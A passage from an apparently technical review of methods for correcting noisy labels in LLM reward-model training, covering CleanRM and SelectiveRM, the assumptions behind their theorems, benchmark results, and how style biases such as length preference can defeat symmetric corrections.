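It then compares the corrected labels with a trusted subset by *optimal transport*, which matches one set of points to another so that the total difference between matched points is as small as possible. The difference between a noisy response and a trusted one is larger when their texts have different representations and when the corrected label differs from the trusted label. Training adjusts the predicted rates to reduce the total difference.

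In the second stage, the method trains a reward model with the general form of the loss correction that Menon and colleagues describe. When the recorded label is "good", the corrected loss is

((1 − ν)ℓ_good − μℓ_bad) / (1 − μ − ν),

where ℓ_good and ℓ_bad are the ordinary losses for the two labels. The formula for a recorded "bad" swaps the losses and the rates. As before, the correction works only if the rates are right, so everything depends on the first stage.

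### What the identifiability theorem assumes

Pan and colleagues state a theorem that the estimated rates converge to the true ones. This looks surprising because the trusted and noisy responses are separate batches, so nobody sees both a true label and a recorded label for the same response. Errors in the two directions can therefore cancel, as in the earlier example, where flip rates of 0.2 and 0.3 looked the same as no errors.

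The first part of Assumption B.4, in the paper's appendix, applies the correction formula separately to the average recorded label among truly good responses and the average among truly bad ones. Computing these averages requires knowing the responses' true labels, which the data don't include.

The training procedure works on individual labels instead. Suppose μ = 0.2 and ν = 0.1. The formula turns every recorded "good" into 1.29 and every recorded "bad" into −0.14. These values average exactly 1 among truly good responses and 0 among truly bad ones. But the trusted labels are always 1 or 0, so individual corrected labels differ from them, and some error remains even at the true rates. The corrected labels are exactly 1 and 0 only when both rates are zero. The theorem therefore does not establish that the procedure finds the right rates, although it may still find useful ones.

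The second part of the assumption requires the matching to pair each response only with closer and closer neighbours. It also requires every such neighbourhood to contain both truly good and truly bad responses, which is nearly the opposite of clusterability, where neighbours share a true label. If we take an expert's judgement as the true label and the representation separates good responses from bad ones, most neighbourhoods will contain only one kind, and the theorem will not apply to them. A representation that separated good from bad more cleanly would leave even fewer neighbourhoods where it applies.

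### CleanRM's results

Pan and colleagues converted ratings from three datasets into two labels and treated these as correct. They kept 5% of the training data as the trusted subset and flipped labels in the rest. They set each response's flip rate using the probability that a model trained on the clean labels predicted for it, and scaled the rates to a chosen average for each label.

The table gives R², the share of the variation in clean test labels that a reward model explains. A model that predicted the average label for every response would score zero. The table includes several methods from earlier sections.

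| Method | Trusted subset | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | No | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Clusterability estimator, one matrix | No | 0.047 | 0.410 | 0.689 |
| Symmetric flips, one rate per example | No | 0.258 | 0.443 | 0.757 |
| Gold Loss Correction, one matrix | Yes | 0.076 | 0.422 | 0.702 |
| TrainRef, the best rival | Yes | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
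| CleanRM with one global rate | Yes | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| CleanRM | Yes | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Gold Loss Correction uses trusted labels, yet it did worse on all three datasets than several methods that use none, including the symmetric-flip method of Aydın and colleagues. CleanRM lost nearly half of its gain on HelpSteer, and more than half on the other two datasets, when the researchers replaced its predicted rates with one global rate. That change also forced the rates for the two flip directions to be equal, so it does not show how much of the loss came from each simplification. But the method of Aydın and colleagues also keeps the two rates equal, and it did much better than either version with a single global setting. This suggests that, for labels flipped in this way, letting the rate vary between examples matters more than separating the two directions.

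R² also penalizes errors in the scale of the scores, while a reward model may only need to rank responses correctly. The reported errors imply that about 90% of HelpSteer's test labels are the same. Suppose that, with this split, 20% of labels flip at random and a model learns to predict 0.8 for every good response and 0.2 for every bad one. It ranks every good response above every bad one, but its R² is only 0.56. Some of the gains in the table could therefore come from restoring the scale of the scores without improving the ranking. CleanRM's advantage also depends on the choice of measure. On HelpSteer, the method of Aydın and colleagues had less than half of CleanRM's average absolute error, at 0.076 against 0.163.

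The researchers then used reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to fine-tune two language models, and tested these models with prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Each score is the share of responses that another language model classified as safe.

| Fine-tuned model | Test | No correction | TrainRef | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | HarmBench | 0.665 | 0.749 | 0.794 |
| | FFT | 0.287 | 0.443 | 0.515 |
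| | DAN | 0.595 | 0.678 | 0.750 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 0.522 | 0.667 | 0.696 |
| | FFT | 0.399 | 0.559 | 0.582 |
| | DAN | 0.463 | 0.540 | 0.575 |

CleanRM came first in all six cases, so its better reward model changed how the language models behaved. However, the judge is instructed to count any refusal as safe, and the tests contain no ordinary requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

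Pan and colleagues leave preference comparisons to future work. The corrected loss would carry over easily, but the matching stage would have to measure how similar two comparisons are and swap the two flip rates whenever the responses switch order.

### Dropping labels that conflict with similar responses

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, published in May 2026 by some of the same researchers, uses no trusted labels. Its method, SelectiveRM, matches recorded labels to the reward model's predictions. As in CleanRM, a match gets a higher penalty if the two responses have different representations or if the label and the prediction disagree. But SelectiveRM matches only a fixed share of the data, such as 80%, and leaves out whatever would get the highest penalties. A response recorded as bad is likely to be dropped if the model rates similar responses highly.

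SelectiveRM was tested on HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF with labels flipped by a procedure from Lin, Yao and Liu's 2024 work on the causes of label noise. It raised R² from 0.087 to 0.308 on HelpSteer, from 0.395 to 0.461 on UltraFeedback and from 0.642 to 0.772 on PKU-SafeRLHF, narrowly beating the best of 15 other denoising methods on each dataset. The smooth-flip-rate method of Cheng and colleagues reached an R² of 0.175 on HelpSteer.

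A version that ignored the similarity between responses, and dropped labels only when they disagreed with the model's predictions, still reached 0.279 on HelpSteer. Most of the benefit therefore came from dropping those labels, and the assumption that similar responses deserve similar scores added little. This is mildly reassuring, because that assumption is very doubtful for texts that differ by one digit. The best share of labels to keep was roughly the share that had not been flipped, which researchers know when they flip the labels themselves but developers do not.

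The paper acknowledges that the method may fail when errors resemble a systematic pattern in clean data. Errors caused by a bias towards length fit this description. As with Cleanlab, the labels that look surprising would include accurate ones that go against the bias, and SelectiveRM would strengthen the bias by dropping some of them.

The gains after fine-tuning were also smaller than CleanRM's. The safety score on HarmBench rose from 0.727 to 0.745 with Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.953 to 0.965 with LLaMA2-7B. The two papers' figures are not comparable, however, because the papers used different language models and planted different errors. Even the uncorrected baseline on HelpSteer had an R² of 0.087 in one paper and −0.187 in the other.

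### What each rule gives the method, and what none of them shows about style

The table sets the planted rules side by side.

| Method | Planted rule | What the experiment grants the method | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FA-DPO | Flip every comparison whose modelled flip probability exceeds 0.8 | Errors follow features that ignore the order of the responses | None identified |
| Single-rate loss | Flip 20% or 40% of labels | A known share of added flips, below one half | Present in the original labels, but nobody knows which ones are wrong |
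| CleanRM | Flip at rates set by the score of a model trained on clean labels | Flip rates follow a learned score, and all trusted labels are correct | None; the ratings count as true |
| SelectiveRM | Flip labels by Lin, Yao and Liu's procedure | A known share of labels to discard | None; the ratings count as true |

A more realistic experiment might flip preferences between responses with similar scores, since people agree less on close pairs. A method that handles these errors could still fail badly with annotators who favour one style, even if the number of errors was the same.

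In a comparison where A is longer and 40% of people truly prefer it, the length-biased annotators, with flip rates of 0.05 and 0.35, record the wrong choice 23% of the time. A near-tie rule could also flip 23% of the labels on this comparison, whichever response is truly preferred.

| | Near-tie flips | Length bias |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of A | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Wrong labels | 23% | 23% |
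| Recorded probability of A | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| After correcting for a symmetric rate of 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

Near-tie flips narrow B's lead without reversing it, and the correction recovers the true preference exactly. The length bias reverses the majority, so the same correction moves the estimate further from the truth. A developer who used the single-rate loss to be safe and assumed a rate of 0.4 would get an estimate of 0.95. Symmetric corrections move the recorded majority share further from one half, so they amplify any bias that produced that majority.

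Near-tie errors are also easier to detect than errors from a style bias. They make labels on close comparisons look random, and a model that has learned the general pattern can be used to identify labels that break it. When annotators consistently favour longer responses, the errors are part of the general pattern, so the warm-up in FA-DPO would teach the language model the bias before the flip model is used to find mislabelled pairs.

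The test data can also hide this failure. Both optimal-transport papers treat ratings as ground truth, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* defends this by noting that Cleanlab flags few errors in them. If the original raters favoured long answers, the "clean" test labels do too, and a reward model scores better by sharing that preference.

Researchers could plant a style bias as easily as the errors above. They could flip 35% of the labels where the shorter response is truly better and 5% where the longer one is, then report accuracy separately for the two kinds of comparison. The test comparisons would need answers that do not depend on taste in length, such as problems with a single correct solution. A method that had only learned to prefer longer responses would do well only on comparisons where the longer response is better.
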